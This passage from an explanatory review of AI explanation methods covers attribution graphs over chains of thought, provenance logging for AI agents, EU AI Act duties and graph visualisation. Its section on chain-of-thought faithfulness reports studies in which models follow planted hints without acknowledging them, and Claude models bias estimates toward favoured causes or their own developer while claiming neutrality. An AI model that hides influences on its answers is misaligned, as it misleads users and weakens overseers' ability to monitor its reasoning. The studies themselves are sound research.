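Suppose the prompt says that Maria paid two instalments late and that she has a permanent job. The model writes "Her late payments outweigh her permanent job", followed by "The bank should refuse the loan". The measurements might look like this:

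| Source | Measured influence on "outweigh" sentence | Share | Measured influence on refusal | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Permanent job | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| "Outweigh" sentence | – | – | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Earlier methods of this type kept only the direct influence of the prompt. CAGE adds up all the paths, including those that run through the model's own sentences, with the same matrix series that circuit tracing uses for pruning. For the refusal, this gives

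$$\text{late payments: } 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68 \qquad \text{permanent job: } 0 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$$

The job gets almost a third of the influence on the refusal, although the −0.3 means that removing it directly made the refusal more likely. The model did consider the job, but judged that the late payments outweighed it. A reader of the graph could easily mistake the job for a reason to refuse. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative values, but this didn't improve the test results, and in one example the totals grew very large and changed sign.

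### Scoring CAGE

To test faithfulness, Walker and Ewetz removed sentences from the prompt one by one, starting with those CAGE ranked highest, and tracked the probability of the original output. A better ranking makes the probability fall faster, which leaves a smaller area under the probability curve. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, multi-step questions and lists of facts. CAGE beat the prompt-only approach in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. For Llama 3 8B on the maths problems, CAGE reduced the area from 0.285 to 0.221 when using the simplest measure of influence.

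The paper's headline figure, an average gain of up to 40%, comes from a different test, which checks whether the prompt sentences needed to solve a maths problem all receive roughly equal credit. The test therefore measures agreement with what people expect, much like the KG-SMILE tests on diabetes questions.

Even the deletion test removes only prompt sentences, so it checks the edges between the model's own sentences only indirectly. Those edges are also easy to overinterpret. In one example, the model had to list three of the five facts in a prompt, and CAGE traced the second and third items partly to the first. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model was keeping track of which facts it had used. That may be right, but the sums would look the same if the first item had influenced the others in another way, such as by setting a format.

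### A feature graph for every written step

Walker and Ewetz call their CAGE graph an attribution graph, the same name Ameisen and colleagues use for their graphs of features. The two kinds of graph also share a formula, but CAGE's nodes are sentences rather than features inside the model, and its edges don't show how the model got from one sentence to the next.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* presents Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which builds a feature graph for each step in a chain of thought. The model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a transcoder replacing the MLP at each layer. For each step, CRV traces influence back from the last token and keeps the part of the graph that accounts for about 80% of that influence. It then summarises this smaller graph as numbers, such as how many features it contains, how active they are and how densely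 they are connected. A classifier trained on these numbers predicts whether the step is correct, without using the step's text or the meaning of any feature.

The researchers tested CRV on true-or-false logic, arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A larger Llama model labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For the first two tasks, a program also labelled the steps, and the researchers kept only those where the two labels matched.

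The results below are AUC scores for ranking wrong steps as more suspicious than correct ones, with 50 again the score for guessing.

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRV trained on logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| CRV trained on word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
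| Best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

CRV did best on every task it was trained on, but what it learned on one task transferred poorly to the others. After training on logic, it did worse than guessing on word problems. Training on all three tasks mostly fixed this. One classifier can therefore learn several patterns of error, but there is no sign of a single pattern that all errors share.

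The ten other methods used Llama's output probabilities or internal activations. None used the text of the step itself, although the researchers note that a simple program can check a step like "15 + 7 = 22". They present CRV as a scientific instrument and say it needs too much computation for routine use.

It would also raise many false alarms. About 6.6% of the steps in the word problems were wrong. If CRV were set to catch 95% of those, it would also flag 79.6% of the correct steps. Out of 1,000 steps, it would flag about 63 wrong ones and 744 correct ones.

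### Why predicting errors doesn't explain them

When CRV flags a step, the step's graph resembles the graphs of earlier mistakes. The flag doesn't identify the mistake or show that the resemblance is related to its cause. On arithmetic, removing the statistics on the nodes' activity and influence lowered the AUC from 92.5 to 88.3, while removing the measures of shape and connection lowered it only to 90.9, so the signal doesn't come mainly from the graph's shape.

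The researchers looked for the cause of one flagged error. Llama had to evaluate $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$. It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication in the model's last layer. When they set this feature to zero at that point, Llama added first and reached the correct answer, 147.

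This is much better evidence than the alarm, because changing the feature changed the outcome. But suppressing a multiplication feature may stop the model from multiplying even when multiplying is correct, and it doesn't explain why the feature was active too early. The paper also reports correcting another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak, and describes the work as a proof of concept, not a general solution.

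CRV's labels also can't identify an unfaithful step. A true statement about Maria's debt would be labelled correct even if the decision was based on her religion.

### Do models write down what influenced them?

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses two tests of whether a chain of thought reflects what affected the answer. In one, a second model predicts how the first would answer a slightly different question, with and without reading the first model's chain of thought. An informative chain of thought should improve the predictions. In the other, researchers change the input in a way that changes the answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence of that change from the chain of thought alone.

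Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the latter type of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said it came from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and Young counted how many of those chains of thought acknowledged the hint.

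Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Some switches may have happened by chance, since each model answered the question only once without a hint.

The rates also depend on the judging method. These are based on Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, while a combination of keyword matching and three other language models gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025 using less explicit hints. They also reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

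The choice of source text also matters. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a graph built from the final answer alone would usually omit it.

Newer models often ignore such hints, which makes the test less informative. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked instead for influence from a model's own values. They asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Then they swapped the two causes and compared the estimates.

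Most models favoured the good cause to some degree. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would favour the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million. It revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, yet wrote firmly that it was ignoring the bet. A Qwen model in the same position wrote that it was aiming for the good cause.

In a more realistic test, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI, while GPT models showed no such bias. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that the estimate was biased. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases were small and that the tests don't rank the models fairly, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. For models without public weights, they mostly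 had only summaries of the chain of thought, so a graph built from that text would show the summary rather than the full chain of thought.

Models may be less able to leave an influence out of their written reasoning if it requires a lot of computation. If a model can't do the computation in a single pass through the network, it has to write it down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on 11 models from six families and found that it generally held. A complicated formula for Maria's credit risk would therefore be more likely to appear in the text than a simple reaction to her religion.

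### What measured influence can repair

A graph of the text omits whatever the text omits, and can make the problem worse. In a graph of Claude's reasoning about the giraffes, the bet would have a node with an objection edge, because Claude wrote that it was ignoring the bet. Anyone who trusted the graph would conclude that the bet had no influence, although the comparison of prompts showed that it did. More careful annotation wouldn't help, because the edge would represent the text correctly.

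Measured influence can recover some of what is missing, because the graph includes the prompt. If Maria's application mentions her religion, that sentence has a node in CAGE's graph even if the model never refers to it. Suppose her religion leads the model to write that her debt is "insurmountable" instead of "manageable", and the sentence about debt leads to the refusal. CAGE's sum over paths could capture this indirect influence of her religion on the decision, whereas a method that measured only direct influence could miss it.

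The edge might still be too faint to notice. Most of the words in the sentence about debt would be the same without her religion, so the figures in her application could be assigned nearly all the influence. Pruning could then remove the edge that changed the outcome. A more direct test is to change the sentence about religion, have the model redo its reasoning from the beginning, and repeat this often enough to separate the effect from ordinary variation between runs.

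Both tests give nodes only to things in the text. The giraffe prompt mentions a good cause, so CAGE could link the sentence about it to the estimate, but the preference that made the cause matter came from the model. Finding out how that preference affected the estimate would require looking inside the network.

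## Recording how an AI agent reached a decision

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching a database, calling another program or sending a payment. Software can record these actions as they happen, so the record doesn't depend on the model's output explaining what it did. A provenance graph links these records so that an auditor can trace a decision back to the data and steps that came before it.

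### The PROV model

Many provenance graphs use the entities, activities and agents defined in PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) requires an entity to have some fixed aspects, so something that changes can become a new entity. For example, the same car can be one entity in Boston and another in Cambridge. Two versions of a policy are likewise two nodes, as are the copies of Maria's credit score from different days. An agent in PROV can be any person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, so it need not be an AI agent.

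The relation names are in the past tense, and most edges point from later things to earlier ones. For example, a payment "was generated by" a payment run, which "used" an approval.

### Tracing a refund backwards

Suppose Omar returns a pair of headphones to an online shop 20 days after delivery and asks for his €120 back. The shop's AI assistant retrieves version 7 of the refund policy, which allows returns within 30 days and requires a person to approve refunds above €100. The assistant looks up the delivery date in the order database and recommends a refund. Dana, a supervisor, approves it, and a payment program sends the money.

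| From | Relation | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €120 payment | was generated by | payment run |
| Payment run | used | approval |
| Approval | was generated by | review |
| Review | used | recommendation |
| Review | was associated with | Dana |
| Recommendation | was generated by | assessment |
| Assessment | used | Omar's request |
| Assessment | used | policy version 7 |
| Assessment | used | delivery date |
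| Assessment | was associated with | AI assistant |
| Delivery date | was generated by | order lookup |
| AI assistant | acted on behalf of | shop |

An auditor tracing the payment's origin starts at the top and follows the edges from the payment to the approval, then to the recommendation, and finally to the request, the policy and the delivery date. Suppose the shop had introduced version 8 of the policy that morning, cutting the return period to 14 days. The trace would end at version 7, so the auditor could see that the assistant had retrieved an outdated policy. Following the edges in the opposite direction from version 7 would find any other payments with the same problem.

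The table has no "was derived from" edge between the recommendation and the policy. PROV reserves that relation for cases where one entity influenced another. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint even though the artist used it while producing the painting. The standard lets whoever builds the graph decide when a derivation holds. Software that adds a derivation edge for every document in a prompt would record influence that may not have occurred, since a language model can ignore retrieved facts.

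Ruling out an influence is easier because, by PROV's definition, an entity can't affect an activity that hasn't started using it. If the assistant looked up the delivery date only after making its recommendation, the lookup can't have influenced that recommendation. The date might still have reached the assistant earlier in another way, such as in Omar's message.

### What happened, what was allowed, and why

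An explanation of the refund can make three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Can a log establish it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | The assistant retrieved version 7 before recommending a refund. | Yes, if the log is accurate and nobody has altered it |
| What was allowed | Dana had the authority to approve €120. | Only together with the rules and permissions in force at the time |
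| Why the model chose it | The assistant recommended a refund because of the 30-day rule. | No |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, makes a similar distinction between edges. The software that runs an agent can log some edges directly, such as "used". People or models infer others afterwards, such as a link from a document to a claim it supports. The agent declares the rest, for example by citing a source, and these edges are the weakest. The survey also separates influence from support, because a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

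A single graph often mixes these origins. TrustGraph's *Explainability*, the documentation for a software product, describes separate graphs for facts, their source documents and the steps of each query. The software records which facts a language model selected, but the model writes the reason for each selection, and that reason may be as unfaithful as any other written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues point out that even a log of every token would not show whether the outcome depended on a particular input. They recommend logging each step and using the remaining resources to replay decisions and have people label which evidence supports which claims.

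For the refund, an engineer could rerun the assessment with version 8 of the policy in place of version 7 and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the assistant recommends a refund in 19 of 20 runs with version 7 and in 2 of 20 with version 8. The estimated effect of the policy is then

$$\frac{19}{20} - \frac{2}{20} = 0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85$$

This is good evidence that the recommendation depends on the policy, provided the model hasn't changed since the original decision. The shop may be unable to check that if another company runs the model.

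### Recording prompts and responses

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends PROV to agents built on language models. In its graphs, each model call is an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response. The graph also records the model's name and settings, and links the call to the tool that made it. Developers add a line of code to each tool they want to record and send their model calls through a wrapper.

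The example is based on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the consequences of different control decisions, another program scores them, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, chooses one. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake could spread through a print with thousands of layers. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, one query can trace it back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, and another can find the later layers it affected.

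The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers used a workflow that imitated the planned one. They showed five kinds of query that the graph supports, but didn't measure how often the graph misses an input or how much the recording slows the system down. One query retrieves the reasoning behind a decision, and the result includes what GPT-4o wrote, which is only the model's own account of its reasoning.

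*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) notes that PROV-AGENT is mainly for agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current agents. A simpler classifier may have no prompt or written response to record, but its decision still depends on its version, how software prepared the data and the rule that turned its output into an action. If a bank used such a classifier to score Maria's application, the provenance graph would need nodes for all three.

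### DNative-Twin's test for a complete record

PROV-AGENT has no dedicated node for permission to act. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes permission part of the record. Its example is two purchasing decisions that both end in "approve" and differ only in how they were reached. In one, the agent reads a current warning about the supplier, the budget check succeeds, and an authorised manager receives the recommendation. In the other, the warning is out of date, the budget check times out, and someone overrides the process informally.

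The system describes everything relevant to a decision at time $t$ with a tuple, or ordered list, called the state $S_t$. It has seven items:

| Symbol | What it contains | Example from the refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $B_t$ | Objects of the decision | Omar's request |
| $K_t$ | Knowledge, with versions | delivery record |
| $P_t$ | Policies, constraints and grants of authority | policy version 7; Dana's approval limit |
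| $T_t$ | Tools and their state | order database, responding normally |
| $H_t$ | Authorised people or machines, with their roles | Dana, supervisor |
| $A_t$ | AI agents and their skills | the assistant |
| $O_t$ | Signals of the outcome | payment confirmation |

A graph that changes over time then connects these items:

$$\mathcal{G}_t = (V_t, E_t, X_t, \phi, \psi, \rho)$$

$V_t$ and $E_t$ are the nodes and edges at time $t$, and $X_t$ holds their attributes. The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ give each node and edge a type, and $\rho$ adds information such as source, version and period of validity. A decision's trajectory is the part of the graph that belongs to that decision.

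The agent's recommendation and the act that puts it into effect, called a commitment, must be separate nodes. A commitment needs a path from a grant of authority that was valid at the time and applied to the case. If Dana could only approve refunds up to €100, her grant would be valid but wouldn't apply to Omar's €120 refund.

Pang and colleagues consider a decision reconstructable if its trajectory $\mathcal{T}$ meets three conditions:

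$$\text{Recon}(\mathcal{T},a)=1 \iff \big[\forall R_j\;\exists v\in \text{Anc}(a):\phi(v)\in R_j\big]\;\land\;\text{OutcomeCovered}(\mathcal{T},a)=1\;\land\;\big[\forall c\in \mathcal{C}(a): c(\mathcal{T})=1\big]$$

The opening bracket requires the nodes that lead to the commitment, called its ancestors, to include at least one of every necessary kind. At a minimum, the necessary kinds are the object of the decision, a piece of evidence, some knowledge or a policy, an AI agent or tool call, an authorised actor and a grant of authority. The graph must also contain the outcome or mark it as pending, and the trajectory must satisfy every declared constraint $c$, such as a rule that the policy had to be in force at the time.

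The PROV graph of Omar's refund fails this test because it has no node for Dana's authority, which adding her approval limit would fix. But the basic test requires only one piece of evidence, so a graph with the delivery date could pass even if the assistant had also read ten documents that nobody logged. A builder can add constraints on the number of items, but only for inputs that someone expects.

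### Replaying a decision and comparing the paths

The "twin" in the system's name is an isolated copy of the recorded state. The software reruns the decision there without sending real orders or payments. It can reuse a tool's original response, run a read-only copy of the tool, or substitute a chosen result such as a timeout. It then compares trajectories $i$ and $j$:

$$D(\mathcal{T}_i,\mathcal{T}_j) = (\Delta V, \Delta E, \Delta X, \Delta P)$$

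The four parts are the differences in nodes, edges, attributes and paths. If a rerun of Omar's case replaces the order lookup with a timeout and the assistant still recommends a refund, the comparison shows that a delivery date no longer supports the recommendation.

Fixed rules then classify the difference to judge whether the new path is acceptable. The difference is benign if the evidence, policies, authority and outcome conditions are still equivalent, material if one of them has changed, critical if the change breaks a mandatory rule, and unresolved if there is too little information to decide. The comparison also shows how changing one input affects the path, which is evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't reveal how the model weighed its inputs.

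### What the evaluation tested

All the tests used simulated agent decisions based on logged business cases, not decisions that a working AI agent had made and recorded. Pang and colleagues started from three public logs of business processes, such as purchasing and travel permits. These logs contain no prompts, grants of authority or machine-readable rules about when a policy applies, so the researchers added those fields themselves and then injected faults.

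The software turned 5,000 travel-permit cases into a graph with 225,290 nodes and 349,116 edges, and a full run took about 9 seconds on one computer. When the researchers removed the policy information they had added, the share of cases that passed the check for traceable policies fell from 100% to zero, so the original log alone couldn't have supported claims about which policy applied.

In a test on seven constructed cases, querying the full graph gave the correct answer to every question. Accuracy was 6% with only the final output and 14% with an ordered list of events. However, only the full graph contained all the information needed for the answers, so its higher accuracy was almost guaranteed.

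The most informative experiment had 300 cases with injected changes, 90 of which should have been classified as unresolved:

| Information available | Unresolved cases found |
| --- | --- |
| Graph only | 0 of 90 |
| Graph and recorded state of the tools | 60 of 90 |
| Graph, state of the tools and verification results | 90 of 90 |

In a related test, the graph-only version classified all 40 tool timeouts as benign because the graph didn't represent timeouts. The perfect score in the last row is less impressive because the researchers had injected the verification results that made it possible. None of the 300 cases was critical, so they don't show whether the system would catch the most serious violations.

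Replaying 50 cases 30 times each under fixed conditions gave identical trajectories. But when the researchers sent 100 cases to commercial language models five times each, the exact repetition rate was 0.87 for DeepSeek and 0.96 for Kimi. A single replay of a real agent's decision could therefore differ from the original by chance.

### Matching the record to a user's question

Omar might ask what the assistant did, why he got a refund rather than store credit, or who can review the decision. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, in *Explanation Ontology*, provide a vocabulary for connecting such questions to a system's output and the knowledge behind it. It builds on PROV-O, the ontology version of PROV, and its formal definition of an explanation amounts to

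$$\text{Explanation} \sqsubseteq \exists\,\text{basedOn}.\text{Knowledge} \;\sqcap\; \exists\,\text{basedOn}.\text{Recommendation} \;\sqcap\; \exists\,\text{conceptualizedBy}.\text{AITask}$$

Every explanation is based on knowledge and a recommendation from the system, and comes from an AI task that addresses the user's question. "Recommendation" covers any output, including a prediction about a patient or a decision about a loan.

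The ontology has 15 types of explanation, each with its own conditions. A trace-based explanation needs a record of the system's steps, which a provenance graph can supply. A contrastive explanation needs the facts that led to one result and those that would have led to another. In Omar's case, the second set is the conditions for store credit, which the assistant may never have looked up. A responsibility explanation needs a record of the people behind the system. Software can infer an explanation's type from the parts present in the graph, and a designer can use the conditions to plan what the system must record.

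This doesn't check whether an explanation is complete or true. If an explanation in the graph has no knowledge attached, standard reasoning software for ontologies won't report an error, because it treats the knowledge as existing but not recorded in the graph. DNative-Twin's test does fail if a required node is missing.

Readers can also infer too much from the type names. In Chari and colleagues' employee retention example, experts give reasons for a few cases and a program learns to predict reasons for the others. The ontology classifies the results as "rationale" explanations, although a predicted reason may not be what produced the prediction about the employee. In their credit approval example, the ontology supports questions about the approval rules, representative customers and the factors that counted for or against an applicant. Maria could ask about those factors, but the quality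 of the answer would depend on the method that identified them.

### Missing, sensitive and altered records

A provenance graph can look complete even when an important input is missing. Suppose the shop's assistant had a stored note that Omar often complains in public, but the logging software didn't record reads from memory. The graph would show the same path from the policy to the payment with or without the note. The log can also omit developer instructions, a change of model version or a tool's silent failure.

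Recording everything also increases privacy risks and storage needs. Wang and colleagues warn that traces may contain confidential documents, passwords and personal data, and recommend collecting less, restricting access, limiting how long records are kept, and encrypting them. DNative-Twin can store a reference to a sensitive document instead of its text, but an auditor then needs access to the document, which must still exist. The travel-permit graph had about 45 nodes per case, not counting prompts or retrieved documents, which would probably take up far more space.

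Whoever runs an agent usually also controls its log and could change it after a complaint. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code that is almost certain to change if the text does, and each record's code also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is record number $i$ and $\|$ means joining two texts. If the shop changed the policy version in an old record, every later code would stop matching. The shop could recalculate all the codes, so it has to deposit the latest one regularly with someone it doesn't control. Even then, checking the codes won't reveal whether the shop failed to write a record or wrote a false one.

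Wang and colleagues compared agent provenance systems and found none whose description established this kind of protection. Their selection wasn't exhaustive, and some systems may have protections that the papers describing them don't mention. The survey also notes a conflict with privacy, since deleting personal data can remove what an auditor needs to check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 12 and 13 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems, and Article 86 applies to decisions made using most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk. Normally, these articles would apply to Maria's loan, because the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not to a shop's refund assistant.

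The original date for these uses was 2 August 2026. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Articles 12 and 13 are in the postponed chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter with the original date, so it probably applies already. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed chapter, so it is unclear whether Maria could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

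Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. A provenance graph that software records during operation could satisfy this duty if it covers those events, although an ordinary log could too. A graph that someone reconstructs after a complaint would not satisfy it. The Act also generally requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so a bank can't solve its privacy problem by deleting them immediately.

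Article 13 is about the organisations that use a system, such as Maria's bank, not the people it affects. The developer must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A graph would help but wouldn't be enough, because the bank can't work out from a record of one decision how accurate the system is or when it tends to fail.

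Article 86 gives Maria a right to an explanation from the bank if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must explain clearly and meaningfully what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. There are exceptions, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. A graph could show that the system produced a score, that an employee reviewed it and which records the employee used, but the bank would still have to turn this into an explanation that Maria can understand. The article doesn't specify whether the "main elements" include what caused the model to give her that score. If they do, the bank will need evidence from tests of the model as well as its logs.

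## Drawing a graph that people can read

The graph of Omar's refund has 12 edges, few enough to read in a table. According to Ameisen and colleagues, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. How someone arranges such a graph and what they leave off the screen affect what people conclude from it.

### Matching the layout to the task

*The State of the Art in Multilayer Network Visualization* sorts the tasks specific to multilayer graphs into four groups: following connections across layers, comparing items across layers, rearranging layers, and comparing whole layers. Someone checking an AI's decision is likely to have one of these more specific tasks:

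| Task | Example | Suitable layout | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a path | Trace Omar's payment back to the refund policy | Node-link diagram, or stacked planes if the path crosses several graph layers | Lines cross, and planes hide one another |
| Compare graph layers | Compare the bank's records with the model's written reasoning | Side-by-side panels | The reader has to remember one panel while looking at another |
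| Find a shared cause | Find the policy version behind two wrong refunds | Node-link diagram, or a matrix if the graph is dense | A matrix shows only direct causes at a glance |
| Spot a missing link | Check that every refund above €100 has an approval | Matrix | An empty cell can have several meanings |

A node-link diagram draws nodes as dots and edges as lines. Stacked planes, also called 2.5D, put each graph layer on its own translucent sheet. A matrix shows the graph as a table of zeros and ones, like the one for the loan graph. If two items share a direct cause, that cause's row has a 1 in both of their columns. A missing edge is easier to notice in a matrix than in a node-link diagram, because the matrix has a cell for every possible edge.

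The survey reports that matrices are easier to read than node-link diagrams for many tasks on large or dense graphs, but not for following paths. At each step, the reader has to find the column where one edge ends and then the row where the next begins. Patterns are also often hard to see until software orders the rows and columns suitably.

Side-by-side panels work best if each node has the same position in every panel. When the graphs have the same nodes and differ only in their edges, an overlay may be better. *Visual Analysis of Multi-outcome Causal Graphs* (2024) overlays the results of three algorithms that infer causes from data, because comparing separate panels is slow and prone to error. It uses black, blue and orange lines set slightly apart. But overlaid layers can clutter and cover one another, while panels become harder to compare as their number grows, according to *HexTiles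 and Semantic Icons for MAUP-Aware Multivariate Geospatial Visualizations* (2024), a paper about maps.

Some layouts draw each graph layer as a line of nodes and show edges only between neighbouring lines. With facts, concepts and decisions in that order, the drawing would leave out an edge that ran straight from a late instalment to a refusal. An auditor needs to see that edge if the bank requires every decision to rest on a concept. Repeating the line of facts on the other side of the decisions would make it visible.

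### Why large drawings become unreadable

If every node can have an edge to every other node, a graph with $n$ nodes can have $n(n-1)$ directed edges, not counting edges from a node to itself:

$$20 \times 19 = 380 \qquad\qquad 200 \times 199 = 39{,}800$$

Ten times as many nodes therefore allow about 105 times as many edges. Real graphs have fewer edges than the maximum. In an attribution graph, for example, influence only runs forward through the model, which rules out at least half of the possible edges.

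A flat drawing of $n$ nodes can join at most $3n-6$ pairs without lines crossing. That is 54 of the 190 pairs for 20 nodes, and 594 of the 19,900 pairs for 200 nodes. Where lines cross, a reader can follow the wrong one and trace a result to something that didn't cause it. A line that runs behind an unrelated node can also look as if it ends there.

Three-dimensional drawings have fewer crossings but more occlusion, where nearer objects hide those behind them. Even if nothing overlaps, a drawing may contain too much for a reader to keep in mind. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) uses the common name "hairball" for a drawing with so many connections that no pattern is visible.

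### An experiment with stacked planes

*2D, 2.5D, or 3D?* (Feyer, Pinaud and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of arranging graph layers: flat, as stacked planes, and on the inside of a hemisphere. It analysed results from 22 people, who viewed randomly generated graphs through a virtual-reality headset. Each graph had three or seven layers of 30 nodes each.

One task was to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes in different layers. With three layers, nine people (41%) answered wrongly using the flat arrangement and four (18%) using the stacked planes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

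The stacked planes did worse when people had to find which of seven layers was connected to the most others. People got 45% of the answers wrong with the stack, compared with 18% with the flat arrangement, and took 139 seconds on average instead of 65. The difference in time was significant. The stack was several metres long in virtual reality, so people had to walk along it and remember a count for each layer, and three of them asked for something to write on.

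No arrangement was best overall. Participants could only move and point, so the experiment doesn't show how stacked planes compare when people can filter or highlight parts of the graph. It is also weak evidence about ordinary screens, where the 2019 survey found no experiments showing that three-dimensional graphs are easier to use. For most explanations of AI decisions, a flat drawing is the safer choice.

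### What each remedy hides

Filtering removes nodes or edges that are too weak or of the wrong kind. It reduces clutter the most, but readers can't tell an edge that the software removed from one that never existed.

Grouping replaces several nodes with one, which hides differences between them. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strength of an edge between two supernodes by adding up what each target feature receives from the source group, then taking a weighted average over the target features. If the target group has two features with equal weight, an edge strength of 0.4 could mean that both receive 0.4, or that one receives 0.8 and the other nothing.

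Expanding on demand starts with a short explanation and adds detail when the user asks. *Explanation as a process* (Finzel, Tafler and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that learns rules about which living things track down which others. A user can ask for the general rule, then why Bobby the rabbit tracks down a dandelion. The system answers that Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. The user can then ask why Bobby is a herbivore, and so on until the system reaches a basic fact. These answers come from the proof behind the classification, so they are faithful to the rules. But the system stores only the steps that succeeded, so a user can't find out which other rules it tried. Users of any system that expands on demand will also miss problems in branches they never open.

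Linked views show the same data in several ways, and selecting something in one view highlights it in the others. The survey describes Detangler, which has one panel for nodes and another for layers. Suppose Maria's June payment appears both in the bank's records and in the model's chain of thought. Selecting the payment also selects both layers. The user can then extend the selection to all items in either layer or only to those in both. Someone who confuses these two options could think the bank's records confirm a claim that appears only in the chain of thought. Linked views also highlight a connection only after someone selects the right item.

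A path search hides everything outside the path it finds. A search from Maria's late payments to the refusal would find the path through high credit risk, even if something else influenced the refusal far more. A user who starts from the wrong factor may therefore miss the main one. The shortest path also may not be the strongest.

### How a threshold can hide the larger influence

Suppose Maria's postcode also affected the bank's model, through 12 features that each respond to a different group of neighbourhoods. An attribution graph might divide the direct influence on the refusal like this:

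| Source | Share of the refusal's input |
| --- | --- |
| High credit risk | 0.50 |
| Neighbourhood features | 12 × 0.04 = 0.48 |
| Error node | 0.02 |

Her late payments provide 0.6 of the input to "high credit risk", and her postcode provides 0.9 of the input to each neighbourhood feature. If all these paths push towards refusal, their total influence is

$$\text{late payments: } 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.30 \qquad \text{postcode: } 12 \times 0.9 \times 0.04 \approx 0.43$$

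Now the software hides every edge below 0.05. All 12 paths from the postcode lose their last step. The only complete path from Maria's details left on this list runs from her late payments through high credit risk. The reader sees a refusal based on her payment record, although her postcode had more influence.

Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would bring back the 12 paths, along with any other edges of that size. It would be better to group the neighbourhood features before filtering, which gives a single edge of 0.48. Grouping them afterwards would be too late, because their edges to the refusal would already be gone. Pruning by total influence, as in circuit tracing, would rank the postcode highly but might still remove most of the features that connect it to the refusal.

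### The attribution-graph browser

Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive browser for attribution graphs. A version of it is part of the open-source library Circuit Tracer and runs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model features. Filtering alone doesn't make these graphs readable. In *DifFRACT*, pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes when they explained an image feature and 493 when they explained a text feature.

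Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe four panes:

- The whole pruned graph, with a control for filtering it further. A node's column gives its token position and its row gives its model layer, with the prompt at the bottom and the possible next words at the top.
- The nodes that most affect the selected node, and those that it most affects.
- Details of the selected feature, including the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it promotes.
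- A subgraph of the nodes that the user has pinned.

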